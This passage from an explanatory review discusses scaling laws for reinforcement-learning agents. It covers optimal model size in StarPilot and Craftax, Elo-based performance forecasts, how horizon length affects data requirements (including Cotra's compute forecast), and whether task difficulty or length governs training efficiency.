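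They then compared networks of different sizes at equal compute, with ten runs of each. At a given budget, a small network has too little capacity and a large one trains on too few frames (observations of a single step), so performance rises and then falls as size increases. They fitted a parabola to this curve and took its peak as the best size for that budget. They measured size in operations per frame, which avoids the problem of counting parameters in convolutional networks. From five budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 operations, they obtained model-size exponents of 0.44 for StarPilot and 0.43 for Craftax. With a hundred times the compute, the best network should therefore be about 7 times as big and train on about 13 times as many frames.

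In the same game, StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues had found exponents of 0.65 for the easy version and 0.54 for the hard one. Careful measurement also lowered the exponent in language modelling, from 0.73 to 0.50. Better measurement may help explain the lower exponent in StarPilot, but the two StarPilot studies also used different learning algorithms, so it may not be the whole explanation. Whether model size is measured in parameters or operations probably matters little here, because widening a network increases both at nearly the same rate. The values of 0.43 and 0.44 are close enough to 0.5 to be consistent with the conjecture that every domain has an exponent of 0.5, but each comes from only five budgets, which is too few to confirm it.

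A forecast of the best model size at 10^18 operations, ten times beyond the fitted data, was 31% too high in StarPilot and 3% too high in Craftax. Neither error reduced performance much, because performance changes little with model size near the optimum. Models of the predicted size scored within 8 Elo points of the best model in StarPilot and within 25 in Craftax.

### An Elo rating for agents that never meet

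To forecast performance as well as size, Zheng and colleagues needed a measure that would follow a simple curve. They built an Elo rating for single agents from imaginary matches. Every fully trained agent played the same 1,024 set-aside levels of each game. For each pair of agents, each level counted as one match, which the agent with the higher return won, and equal returns gave each agent half a win. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the win rates to get each agent's rating.

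The rating depends only on which agent did better on a level, not on how much better, so it removes the unevenness that a game's scoring system creates. But an agent that always finishes one point ahead of its rival gets the same credit as one that always finishes fifty points ahead. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that where rewards have a real meaning, people may learn little of what they want to know from a forecast of Elo.

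Along the frontier, Elo rose by 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. An agent with ten times the compute of another should do better on about 80% of levels in StarPilot and 78% in Craftax. These slopes correspond to exponents of 0.60 and 0.56 for playing strength, less than half the 1.25 that Jones found in Hex. By this measure, single agents do scale sublinearly, unlike Hex agents. The comparison is weak because a stronger Hex player can exploit its opponent's mistakes, whereas two StarPilot agents are scored separately, and chance can decide which scores higher.

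Zheng and colleagues fitted straight lines to mean return, but these extrapolated badly, and in Craftax the line did not fit even the smaller runs. A more flexible formula may do better. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* reports that a formula covering model size and number of frames together accurately extrapolated Hilton and colleagues' return curves for hard StarPilot.

### How good the forecasts were

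At 10^18 operations, the Elo line predicted a rating of 1,152 for StarPilot, and the best agents reached 1,111. For Craftax it predicted 2,043, and the best agents reached 2,088. Zheng and colleagues convert these gaps into win rates. An agent with the predicted StarPilot rating would beat one with the actual rating 55.8% of the time instead of 50%, an error of 5.8 percentage points. The error for Craftax was 6.4 points in the other direction.

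They also trained agents with 10^19 operations, a hundred times the largest budget in the fit. Comparing a full range of sizes would have taken too much compute, so they trained only the size given by their law. This time the predictions for both games were about 80 Elo points too high, an error of 11.3 percentage points for StarPilot and 11.4 for Craftax.

That is good for an extrapolation over two orders of magnitude, and better than anything earlier studies of single agents had tested. But on the fitted slopes, a shortfall of 80 points is equivalent to losing more than half the compute. The last tenfold increase in compute should have added 224 points in Craftax, but it added 98 over the best agents at 10^18 operations, or 123 over those of the prescribed size. In StarPilot it added about 200 points instead of 241. The Craftax curve may be starting to flatten, or the size and settings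 that the laws prescribed may no longer have been the best ones. The results can't show which, because only one size per game was tested at that budget.

The largest Craftax agents nevertheless set a record, averaging 54.0% of the maximum reward. The best previously published agent, Hamon's *transformerXL_PPO_JAX* (2024), scored 20.6% using a 5-million-parameter transformer, a type of network common in language models. A year before the new result, *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) had put that agent's score at 18% and called the game unsolved.

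Zheng and colleagues' agents trained on 135 billion frames and Hamon's on 4 billion, so the record shows efficient use of compute but not of experience. More frames alone would probably not have been enough, since Matthews and colleagues had found that training their best agent for 10 billion steps instead of 1 billion barely improved it. The record also did not depend on the largest budget. With a hundredth of the compute, Zheng and colleagues' best agents already averaged about 65 points, or 29% of the maximum, and the hundredfold increase raised this to 54%.

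### When the smaller model wins

Zheng and colleagues found a stretch of inverse scaling in Craftax below the range in which they fitted their size law. Of the two network sizes they compared, the larger did better at 10^14 operations, the smaller at 3·10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. The optimal model size thus fell for a while as compute grew, whereas under the power law it would only rise.

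They trace this to a detail of the rules. On most floors, the player must defeat eight enemies before the way down opens. On the top floor, the way down to the dungeon is open from the start, so fighting earns points but is optional. Fighting is also easier to learn than entering the dungeon, because the entrance is inside a mountain and the player has to find a way through the rock. Up to 10^14 operations, agents of both sizes improved mainly by fighting better and hardly ever reached the dungeon. At 3·10^14, the agents had learned to enter it and had largely stopped fighting on the way.

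An agent that keeps its old skills while learning new ones needs more capacity, which favours a larger network. If each new skill replaces an old one, the agent can reuse its existing capacity, and a smaller network has the advantage because it trains on more frames for the same compute.

Matthews and colleagues had noticed a similar trade-off two years earlier. Their agents became less likely to defeat a zombie as training went on, especially the strongest type of agent, which spent more time underground. They had designed the rewards to encourage agents to go there. In an early version, every achievement was worth 1 point, and agents learned to avoid the dungeons because they usually died soon after arriving, so the designers made the harder achievements worth more. A different choice of points could well have moved or removed the stretch of inverse scaling.

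Zheng and colleagues connect the pattern with ray interference, which *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) identified as a cause of long plateaus in reinforcement learning. Ray interference requires that learning one part of a task makes the agent worse at another, and that the agent learns more slowly about things it does badly. In the paper's smallest example, an agent faces one of two situations and has to choose between two actions, with a different action correct in each situation. If J is the probability that it chooses correctly in one situation, the policy gradient for that situation is proportional to J·(1 − J), compared with 1 − J in supervised learning, where a teacher always supplies the right answer. The extra factor of J arises because the agent can only discover the right action by trying it. When J is 0.01, the learning signal is a hundred times weaker than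 in supervised learning.

The two situations also share a parameter, so progress in one pushes the agent towards the wrong action in the other. The agent tends to master one situation while its chance of choosing the right action in the other falls towards zero, where learning almost stops. The total reward then stays flat for a long time before the agent starts to learn the other situation. Schaul and colleagues found that about 20% of their runs passed through an extremely flat plateau. With eight situations instead of two, the agent hit more plateaus, and each took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. The effect vanished when each situation had its own network. It also vanished under supervised learning, even with the shared parameter.

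Schaul and colleagues' theory only partly fits Craftax. It explains why learning stalls, but not why a smaller network should overtake a larger one. In their example the two parts of the task compete for a parameter, whereas in Craftax the behaviours themselves also compete, because an agent that heads straight for the dungeon has less time to fight. Zheng and colleagues present their account of the reversal as a conjecture. They write in their analysis that the pattern resembles ray interference, but in their conclusion they claim to have discovered ray interference in Craftax. Their evidence is that the success rates for fighting and for entering the dungeon changed at the budget where the smaller network took the lead. A more direct test would be to lock the first entrance as well and see whether the reversal disappears.

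Even so, the reversal is the main reason they doubt that a single scaling law holds for arbitrary environments. The optimal model size depended on how one game's rules happened to fit its rewards, and they expect another learning algorithm might scale differently in the same game. A researcher with budgets of only 10^14 and 3·10^14 operations would have concluded that larger budgets call for smaller networks. Zheng and colleagues' fits for Craftax avoid this error because they exclude 10^14 operations when fitting the training settings and start at 10^15 for model size. The problem should not recur in Craftax at larger budgets, since the agent must fight on every later floor before it can go on, but in a new environment nobody would know in advance which budgets to exclude.

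## Horizon length and the data an agent needs

At a budget of 8.6·10^16 operations, the best Dota 2 agent trains on about 550,000 interactions per parameter, whereas the best language model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Hilton and colleagues suspect a longer horizon causes this difference. But "horizon" has at least five meanings in this field, and people often mistake a result about one for a result about another.

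### Five meanings of "horizon"

An episode in Dota 2 is one game, which typically takes about 20 minutes. Some researchers use "horizon" to mean the length of an episode or a limit on that length. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) use it to mean the maximum number of interactions an agent may use in one attempt at a task.

The discount rate usually sets a shorter span. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which forecasts how much compute it might take to train an AI that transforms the economy, notes that OpenAI's Dota 2 program played strongly with a horizon of only about 2 minutes. Rewards much further ahead hardly affected its training. This span is a setting of the learning algorithm, so a researcher can change it without changing the game. Hilton and colleagues vary this span and call it the horizon length, h.

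The delay between an action and its reward, by contrast, is a property of the game. A well-timed blow may earn a reward within a second, while a decision about which part of the map to defend may earn one only after ten minutes. A learner with a 2-minute span gives that decision almost no credit for the reward.

Cotra's "effective horizon length" is how much data the learner must process, on average, to tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. This amount depends on how long rewards are delayed, but also on how rare and noisy they are, how much chance affects outcomes, and whether some very important situations seldom occur. In Dota 2, a few seconds of fighting might be enough to judge a change in how the agent times its attacks, while a change in its strategy might take many whole games.

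The fifth meaning is human working time, and it describes what a trained model can do. On episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), David Rein of the AI evaluation group METR defined a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks at which it succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long they take people. By this measure a game of Dota 2 is a 20-minute task, regardless of the discount rate or how many games the agent needed to learn it. METR (2026) warns that all of its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work together.

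### How unrelated rewards become noise

Hilton and colleagues worked out the effect of h for the simplest case, in which the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. Their MNIST task fits this case because each digit is random. They set the discount rate to γ = 1 − 2/(h+1), which gives the rewards the same weighted average delay as counting the next h rewards equally and ignoring the rest. With h = 1, γ is 0 and only the immediate reward counts.

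A longer horizon makes learning harder in this task as follows:

1. The agent labels a digit and gets a reward of 0 or 1. The learner credits the label with this reward, plus γ times the next reward, γ² times the one after, and so on.
2. The later digits have nothing to do with the label, so the later rewards carry no information about whether it was right.
3. The value function soon learns the average of these later rewards and subtracts it. Their random variation around the average remains.
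4. Multiplying a reward by γ multiplies its variance by γ², and the variances of independent rewards add up. The remaining noise therefore has a variance of γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …, or γ²/(1−γ²), times that of a single reward.
5. Since γ is also (h−1)/(h+1), this factor equals (h−1)²/(4h), which is (h + 1/h − 2)/4.
6. The noise is independent of the digit and the label, so it simply adds to the variance that the policy gradient would have had anyway.

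The variance of the gradient is therefore the sum of a fixed part, which comes from the task itself, and a part that grows almost linearly with h. Averaging over twice as much experience halves the variance, so if a longer horizon doubles it, the learner can compensate exactly by using twice as much data for each update. The number of interactions needed to reach a given performance should also be a constant plus a term nearly proportional to h.

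How much this matters depends on the ratio of the two parts. Suppose that noise with the variance of a single reward adds 10% to the fixed part.

| h | γ | Noise, relative to one reward's variance | Data needed, relative to h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.882 | 3.5 | 1.35 |
| 256 | 0.992 | 63.5 | 7.35 |

Raising the horizon h from 1 to 16 increases the data requirement by only 35%, because the fixed part still dominates. Raising it from 16 to 256, another sixteenfold increase, multiplies the requirement by 5.4. Doubling h from 256 to 512 would increase the requirement by 87%. The requirement becomes nearly proportional to h only when h is already large.

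A longer horizon requires more data because the later rewards vary. If they were always the same, the value function would remove them completely, and in this derivation a longer horizon would require no extra data.

The result holds only approximately, even in the toy case. It applies to the basic policy gradient with separate networks for the policy and the value function, and it ignores the small errors that the noise causes in the value estimates. The independence assumption also fails in most environments, because actions affect later rewards. A learner with γ = 0 is ideal for labelling digits, but in Dota 2 it would never learn to give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

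### The MNIST experiment

To test the prediction, Hilton and colleagues trained agents with ten values of h between 1 and 256, running each setting 20 times and averaging the middle 16 runs. They switched off a second mechanism that normally shortens the span over which the algorithm assigns credit, so that only γ would affect that span. The digits, the right answers and the rewards were the same at every h. A longer horizon only made the learner give each label credit or blame for the labels that followed.

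Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions each network needed to reach a 1% failure rate on the training digits. For every network size, the number rose almost linearly with h, as the theory predicts, though the fit was worse for larger networks and shorter horizons. At very short horizons the number fell as h increased, whereas in theory h = 1 should require the fewest interactions. They suspect that the training settings caused this, perhaps the learning-rate schedule or the way the algorithm rescales rewards. They had also made the initial batch size proportional to the square root of h, but later thought that a constant plus a multiple of h would have made more theoretical sense.

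In the scaling laws fitted at each horizon, raising h from 1 to 256 multiplies by 4.8 the compute at which a network with about a million parameters is the efficient choice. For a network with 62,000 parameters, the factor is only 2.2. Training with a horizon 256 times longer therefore took between two and five times as much compute, which corresponds to 2% to 6% rather than the 10% assumed in the table.

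These factors are rough because all agents trained on the same 34 million digits, which was too few for those with long horizons. At long horizons, the larger networks never reached the compute-efficient frontier, so the laws fitted there extrapolate beyond the performance the agents attained.

### Why the coefficient changes and the exponent need not

Suppose that a longer horizon multiplies the number of interactions that every network needs, at every level of performance, by the same factor k. Each network then does with k times the compute what it did before, so the network that used to be best at budget C is now best at k·C. If the optimal size was N = a·C^b, it becomes

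N = a·(C/k)^b = (a·k^(−b))·C^b.

The coefficient has shrunk and the exponent b is the same. With b = 0.5 and k = 100, the best network for any given budget is a tenth as big as before.

The argument depends on k being the same for all networks. This should be true at long horizons, where doubling h roughly doubles the data every network needs. At short horizons, the part of the data requirement that doesn't depend on h still matters, and its share may differ between networks, so the exponent could shift as well.

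The factor k could also grow during training. Hilton and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn skills that bring reward quickly before those that bring it slowly, which would lengthen its horizon in a broader sense. If k grew as C^0.25, for instance, the network that was best at C would be best at C^1.25, so an exponent of 0.5 would fall to 0.4.

The fitted exponent fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to around 0.77 at h = 16 and 32, and to 0.66 at h = 256. Hilton and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training at long horizons and think the values there are probably too low. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the case for a constant exponent rests mainly on theory, with only partial support from the experiment. Their abstract accordingly says that the horizon "mostly" changes the coefficient.

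Zhang and colleagues cite the result without this qualification. They use it to support a method for adjusting the maximum number of interactions in an episode, which is a different kind of horizon, and the MNIST task has no episodes. In their own experiments on AppWorld, a test in which language-model agents complete tasks by operating software, the success rate rose with the number of interactions allowed and then levelled off, while the cost of training kept rising.

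### Does the horizon explain the gap between MNIST and Dota 2?

Hilton and colleagues report a 2,000-fold difference in training between Dota 2 and MNIST for h = 1, which matches the ratio of compute in their fitted laws. The difference in interactions is about 6,000-fold, because they count three times as many operations per parameter per interaction for MNIST. A network with 100,000 parameters is the efficient choice after about 11 million MNIST digits or 69 billion Dota 2 steps.

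They conjecture that such gaps arise because environments differ in horizon length in a more general sense, namely how long rewards are delayed relative to the actions the agent is currently learning. They suggest that the discount rate sets only an upper limit on this delay.

The MNIST results support the mechanism but fall far short of explaining a gap this large. If each extra step of horizon had the same effect in Dota 2 as in MNIST, a 2,000-fold increase would require a horizon of well over 100,000 steps. The agent would have to act about a thousand times a second to fit that many steps into two minutes of play, the span Cotra gives for OpenAI's program. The conjecture holds only if unrelated rewards add far more noise, relative to the fixed part, in Dota 2 than in MNIST. That is possible, since a given action does not cause many of the events in a Dota 2 game, but nobody has measured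 it in these experiments.

Other differences between the tasks could contribute, such as the fact that an MNIST agent never needs to explore. Coefficients can also differ widely without delayed reward. Hilton and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models trained to generate small images needed about 20 times as much training as language models.

### Effective horizon length in Cotra's forecast

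The size of this coefficient matters a great deal for forecasts. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative AI as

training compute = F · H · K·P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person would take in during one second, which for a language model is about three or four words, as the French AI safety centre CeSIA explains in its account of the forecast. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of samples the model needs, each lasting one horizon.

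In one of Cotra's examples, a model learns to pick up unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. She assumes a network with about 3 billion parameters that performs 10^11 operations per subjective second. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the network needs around 65 billion samples. People take hours to get good at a new game, so she sets the horizon H to one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Training then takes about 2·10^25 operations, which she priced at 200 million dollars in 2020. With a horizon of one second, it would cost less than 60,000 dollars by the same formula.

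Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She argued that H could be years long by first noting that people learn new skills from far less experience than neural networks do. She thought a transformative model would probably need the same ability, and she doubted that researchers could design it by hand. They might have to train a model to be a good learner, as natural selection did with animals, and it could take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

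Her short case had a median horizon of about 32 seconds and a median compute requirement of about 10^31 operations. These medians rose to about 9 hours and 3·10^34 operations in the medium case, and to about a year and 10^38 operations in the long case. According to CeSIA, she gave the short, medium and long cases weights of 15%, 30% and 20%, and gave the remaining weight to other ways of estimating the requirement.

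Cotra also gave several reasons why the effective horizon could be much shorter than the task. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the result. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long ones. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to longer ones. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides some evidence for the last of these. In experiments with Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer and harder ones without further training.

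Long-term skills may also be easier to learn than short-term ones. Cotra imagines an agent that must learn to control a complicated body and gets its only reward for moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is hard, but it has a short horizon. The choice of direction has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but there is very little to learn. If N parts of the training concern walking and M concern direction, the average horizon is

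(N·1 + M·10,000)/(N + M).

With 1% of the training devoted to direction, the average is about 101 steps, far below 10,000 but still a hundred times the horizon of walking. With 0.01%, the average falls to about 2 steps. She suggests that the Dota 2 program benefited similarly, because its excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy over the whole game.

Nobody knows what the mixture would be for a transformative model, and the average horizon depends heavily on it. In another of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the data goes to skills on the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder goes to the next timescale, and so on from one second up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

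### What the experiment confirmed and corrected

The MNIST experiment supports Cotra's expectation that data requirements eventually grow in proportion to the horizon and that the exponent can stay the same, but it shows that the requirements are not proportional to the horizon throughout. Part of the data requirement is fixed, so doubling the horizon less than doubles the data needed, unless the fixed part is negligible. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether it ever is for realistic tasks. In this respect, a forecast that simply multiplies by the delay of rewards would overestimate the compute needed.

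But the experiment cannot show that Cotra's formula overestimates the total. She defined effective horizon length, H, so that data requirements are proportional to it, and her definition accounts for rare and noisy rewards, which the MNIST task leaves out. The uncertain step is converting a length of time, such as a human generation, into a value of H, and the experiment tests only one part of that step, the effect of the horizon set by the discount rate.

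*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines the related assumption that the amount of data needed is proportional to the number of parameters, N, with the horizon length as the multiplier. Chinchilla's scaling law, with its model-size exponent of 0.50, agrees with this, but many other measurements do not. Hilton and colleagues' exponents of 0.40 to 0.80 would mean that data grows as anything from N^1.5 to N^0.25. The essay doesn't treat these results as a refutation, because the measurements are noisy and even world-class teams have got these exponents wrong. It concludes that a task's horizon length is hard to measure in practice and questions its use in forecasts.

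More recent discussions tend to mix Cotra's horizon length with human working time. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition to explain why language models do worse on long tasks, arguing that they are trained almost entirely on short ones, which are cheap and easy to grade. The two quantities may well be connected in this way, but the group acknowledges in a footnote that its definition differs from hers.

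Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* goes further and argues that a horizon of seconds is ruled out, because existing models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This does not follow, because Cotra's short horizon describes how much experience it takes to judge a change during training, and a model trained with a short horizon may be able to do much longer tasks. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next token and then completed hours of work would be evidence for short horizons.

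Astral Codex Ten also argues that the choice of horizon made little difference to the forecast. It says Cotra's main mistake was to expect algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Keeping only the brain-based estimate with a horizon of hours to days does barely change her average, because the higher and lower estimates cancel out. But her short and long cases are seven orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would take almost 13 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten says Cotra expected, and about seven years at the 10.7-fold rate it reports for recent years.

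## Is it horizon or difficulty that sets efficiency?

Horizon length has a reputation as the main thing that makes reinforcement learning expensive, with difficulty playing little part. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The hard mode of a game has the same scaling exponents as the easy mode.
2. A longer horizon increases the amount of data an agent needs.
3. Therefore the horizon, not the difficulty, governs how efficiently an agent learns.

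Both premises come from Hilton and colleagues, who did not draw this conclusion. In their 2025 survey, Sengupta and colleagues state that difficulty raises compute needs but "does not affect scaling exponents", and they take this as a sign that horizon length is a key factor in efficiency. Hilton and colleagues wrote only that the difficulty mode "does not obviously have any particular effect" on the exponents. They did not detect an effect in three noisy games, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

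The survey also claims that the small size of the best reinforcement learning models correlates with horizon length. These experiments cannot show this, because Hilton and colleagues never measured the horizons of Procgen or Dota 2. They controlled the horizon only in the MNIST task, the only setting where the best networks are not smaller than language models. The survey's mistaken comparison with the exponents of language models is in the same passage.

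Zhang and colleagues separate the number of steps a task takes from how hard it is to think through. Going through a long list item by item takes many steps but little thought, while a hard question may need a lot of thought but only one step. Many tasks that people call difficult are both long and hard, so a fair comparison has to hold one fixed.

### Easy and hard modes in Procgen

Hilton and colleagues trained agents on both modes of three Procgen games, once with networks of increasing width and once with networks of increasing depth. This gives six comparisons of the optimal-model-size exponent between the two modes.

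| Game | Width, easy | Width, hard | Depth, easy | Depth, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| StarPilot | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FruitBot | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The hard mode has the lower exponent in three comparisons and the higher one in the other three, so difficulty has no consistent effect on it. The exponents do still differ between modes. In StarPilot with wider networks, a hundredfold increase in compute requires a network 20 times as big in the easy mode and 12 times as big in the hard mode. But changing the performance measure moved the CoinRun exponents by 0.05 to 0.07, more than the gap between that game's modes. With only three games and this much noise, a real effect of 0.05 would have gone unnoticed.

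The exponent of optimal model size depends only on the ratio of α_N to α_E, so it can also stay the same while other exponents change. In StarPilot with deeper networks, α_N and α_E both fell from about 0.8 in the easy mode to 0.38 in the hard mode. Taken at face value, the fits imply that a network four times too big wastes nearly three quarters of the compute in the easy mode but only half in the hard mode.

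Another weakness is that the two modes of a game look very similar. Much of what an agent learns in Procgen is how to recognise objects from pixels, which it has to do in either mode. Hilton and colleagues believe this is why the exponents for a game's two modes tend to be closer to each other than to those of other games. The exponents may therefore reflect learning to recognise objects more than learning to play the game. A stronger test would vary the difficulty in a game that gives the agent a list of objects and their positions instead of an image.

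Intrinsic performance also does not capture part of what people mean by difficulty. If every point in the hard mode took fifty times as much compute as in the easy mode, the function that converts returns into compute would account for the whole difference, and the fitted exponents could be the same. Hilton and colleagues suggest that people judge a task easy when an agent can get a near-perfect score with little compute, even if the last few points take a lot more.

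### One test for difficulty, another for horizon

Two difficulty modes can have the same exponents and still need different amounts of compute. In CoinRun, the odds of failure can be compared directly between modes. According to the fits by Hilton and colleagues, an agent needs about 1.2·10^15 operations to reach one failure for every ten successes in the easy mode and 6·10^16 in the hard mode, or 48 times as much. The gap widens as the standard rises, from about 28-fold at four failures for every ten successes to about 75-fold at three failures for every hundred.

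The gap widens because the odds of failure fall more slowly in the hard mode, with an exponent of 0.40 compared with 0.48 in the easy mode. The paper's main text reverses these values, but only the order in its appendix agrees with the other fitted constants. The earlier forecasts for ten times the compute should therefore be swapped, so that a failure rate of 10% falls to about 3.6% in the easy mode and 4.2% in the hard mode. The difference between the exponents is small and may be noise. If it is real, difficulty does change an exponent, the one that describes how fast performance improves.

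The argument's main flaw is that it judges difficulty by its effect on the exponent of model size, but horizon by its effect on the compute needed. Neither clearly affects the exponent, since a longer horizon in the MNIST task mostly left it unchanged too. But both increase the compute needed. Lengthening the MNIST horizon from 1 to 256 took between two and five times as much, while switching CoinRun to its hard mode took dozens of times as much. We can't conclude from these numbers that only horizon matters. We also can't rank the two causes, because nobody knows how many steps of horizon correspond to one change of mode.

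The size of the best network supports the same conclusion. In theory, a longer horizon makes the best network for a given budget smaller. At 8.6·10^16 operations, the best CoinRun network grows from about 190,000 parameters in the easy mode to 350,000 in the hard mode, and the best FruitBot network grows from 140,000 to 360,000. The best StarPilot network shrinks from 690,000 to 400,000. So in two of the three games, the hard mode does not behave like a task with a longer horizon. Extra capacity appears to help more in the hard mode of those two games, although the fits are too rough to establish this.

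### Making a task longer and changing nothing else

The MNIST evidence about horizons is limited because Hilton and colleagues lengthened the horizon only in the learning algorithm, and the task gave the agent nothing to explore. They note that their analysis also leaves out the need to practise on easier tasks first. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds inconclusive evidence that longer tasks need proportionally more data, and a weakly positive theoretical case for this.

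*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* instead lengthened the tasks themselves, keeping the decision rules and reasoning structure the same and changing only how many actions a solution takes. In 9×9 Sudoku, for example, the number of empty cells sets the length. The main model had 1.7 billion parameters, according to labindex's short entry on the study, *horizon length*.

Length alone destabilised training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that success rose steadily on the shorter puzzles but eventually collapsed on those with 20 to 30 empty cells. One cause is exploration. If an agent makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all H moves right with probability p^H. At p = 0.9 it solves 35% of puzzles with 10 moves but only 4% of those with 30, so it rarely has a success to learn from. The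 other cause is credit assignment, since a failure at the fiftieth step also counts against the 49 steps before it.

The same formula shows why length and difficulty are hard to separate. An agent with a 10% error rate per step completes 10 steps about as often as an agent with a 1% error rate completes 100, roughly 35% of the time. Making each step ten times easier thus offsets making the task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that small gains in accuracy per step greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. Going from 99% to 99.5% per step doubles the task length a model can complete half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

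*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that two changes made training stable again. One let the agent take several actions at once, such as filling three cells in a single turn. The other broke the task into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block. Neither change alters the puzzle or the logic needed to solve it. The instability came from the number of separate decisions the agent made before it received useful feedback, and designers can often choose that number.

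After training with these methods on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells, the model could solve some longer ones with 45. But WisPaper notes that it struggled with puzzles that required a solving technique that did not appear in training. This suggests that needing a new kind of reasoning adds difficulty beyond that of extra length.

Even this careful design may not isolate length completely, since a Sudoku with more empty cells also starts with fewer clues. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) measured a similar side effect in multi-step workflows, using supervised training on correct actions instead of reinforcement learning. A model trained on 4-step tasks got every action right on tasks of that length. The researchers then gave it longer tasks and supplied the correct history before each action, so that its earlier mistakes could not affect later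 actions. Its accuracy per action still fell to 69% on 8-step tasks and 50% on 16-step tasks. Individual decisions were therefore harder in longer tasks, but the paper notes that its design cannot separate the effect of length from that of having more and larger intermediate results to track.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) removes that complication by testing every agent on the same task. The agents learned to reach goals by imitation, and the distance to the training goals varied from agent to agent. At test time, a perfect planner gave each agent a series of subgoals at a fixed distance. Agents trained on more distant goals were worse at reaching nearby ones. But performance did not fall steadily as training goals moved further away, and the study concludes that distance alone cannot fully explain the decline.

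### The price of length depends on the algorithm

How much a long task costs also depends on how the agent learns. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, compare the policy gradient with evolution strategies, an older method that changes the network's parameters at random and keeps the changes that work. Suppose an agent takes H actions and gets one reward R at the end. The policy gradient update is

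(R − b) · [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_H|s_H)],

where b is the average reward the learner subtracts. The bracket has one term for each action. If these terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action has much influence on R, their variances add up, and the noise in the update grows in proportion to H. Evolution strategies draw one random change to the parameters, play the whole episode with the altered network, and shift the parameters towards changes that led to high rewards. Each episode contributes one random term, however many actions it contains.

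Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested this on Sudoku with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells, using a 4-billion-parameter language model that was rewarded only for finishing a puzzle. The two kinds of method were competitive with 5 and 10 empty cells, but evolution strategies led by 12.5 percentage points with 15. This result is encouraging but not decisive, because the test set had only 32 puzzles at each length and the lead amounts to four puzzles. Longer puzzles also remained harder for evolution strategies, because the altered networks earned more similar rewards.

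The reward can matter just as much. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives a language model credit for partial progress on long problems. Averaged over training, the model could learn from around 95% of its attempts, compared with around 0.2% when it was rewarded only for the final outcome. Length alone therefore doesn't determine how much data an agent needs, because two tasks with the same number of steps can differ greatly in how often an attempt teaches the agent anything.

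### Varying depth and logic separately

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether difficulty changes an exponent. It introduces ScaleLogic, a generator of logic puzzles with separate settings for the number of inference steps a proof needs and the kinds of inference it uses. A model reads a set of facts and rules and picks the one statement out of four that follows from them. The generator builds a proof for each statement, working backwards from the conclusion to the facts, then breaks three of the four proofs by removing or altering a fact or rule. Since the flaw can be anywhere in a proof, the model cannot find the answer by checking only the beginning or end of each one.

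In the simplest logic, every rule has the form "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal". Each of the four richer logics keeps everything from the one before and adds an operator:

- "And" makes a rule depend on several facts at once.
- "Not" makes the model keep track of whether a statement is true or false.
- "Or" allows a rule to have several possible conclusions, which the model has to narrow down.
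- "For all" introduces general rules, such as "anyone who is a cat is a mammal", which the model has to apply to particular individuals.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model separately for each logic and each proof depth D, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. They counted the training steps, T, it needed to answer 90% of new puzzles correctly. In every logic, T followed a power law, T = a·D^γ, which fitted better than exponential growth.

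The exponent γ rose with every added operator, from 1.05 in the simplest logic to 1.67 with "and", 1.77 with "not" and eventually 2.60 with "for all". Doubling the depth of a proof therefore takes about twice as much training in the simplest logic and six times as much in the richest. Quadrupling the depth takes about 4 and 37 times as much, respectively. In the simplest logic, the model mainly has to learn to add one more link to a chain, so each extra link takes about the same amount of training. In richer logics, every extra level brings more combinations to check.

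ScaleLogic doesn't contradict the finding about easy and hard modes, because this γ describes how the amount of training grows with depth, while the Procgen exponents describe how the best network size grows with compute. It does undermine the conclusion people draw from that finding, because the kind of reasoning a task involves determines how much more training extra length requires. Horizon and difficulty multiply each other's effect, so it makes little sense to ask which one sets efficiency.

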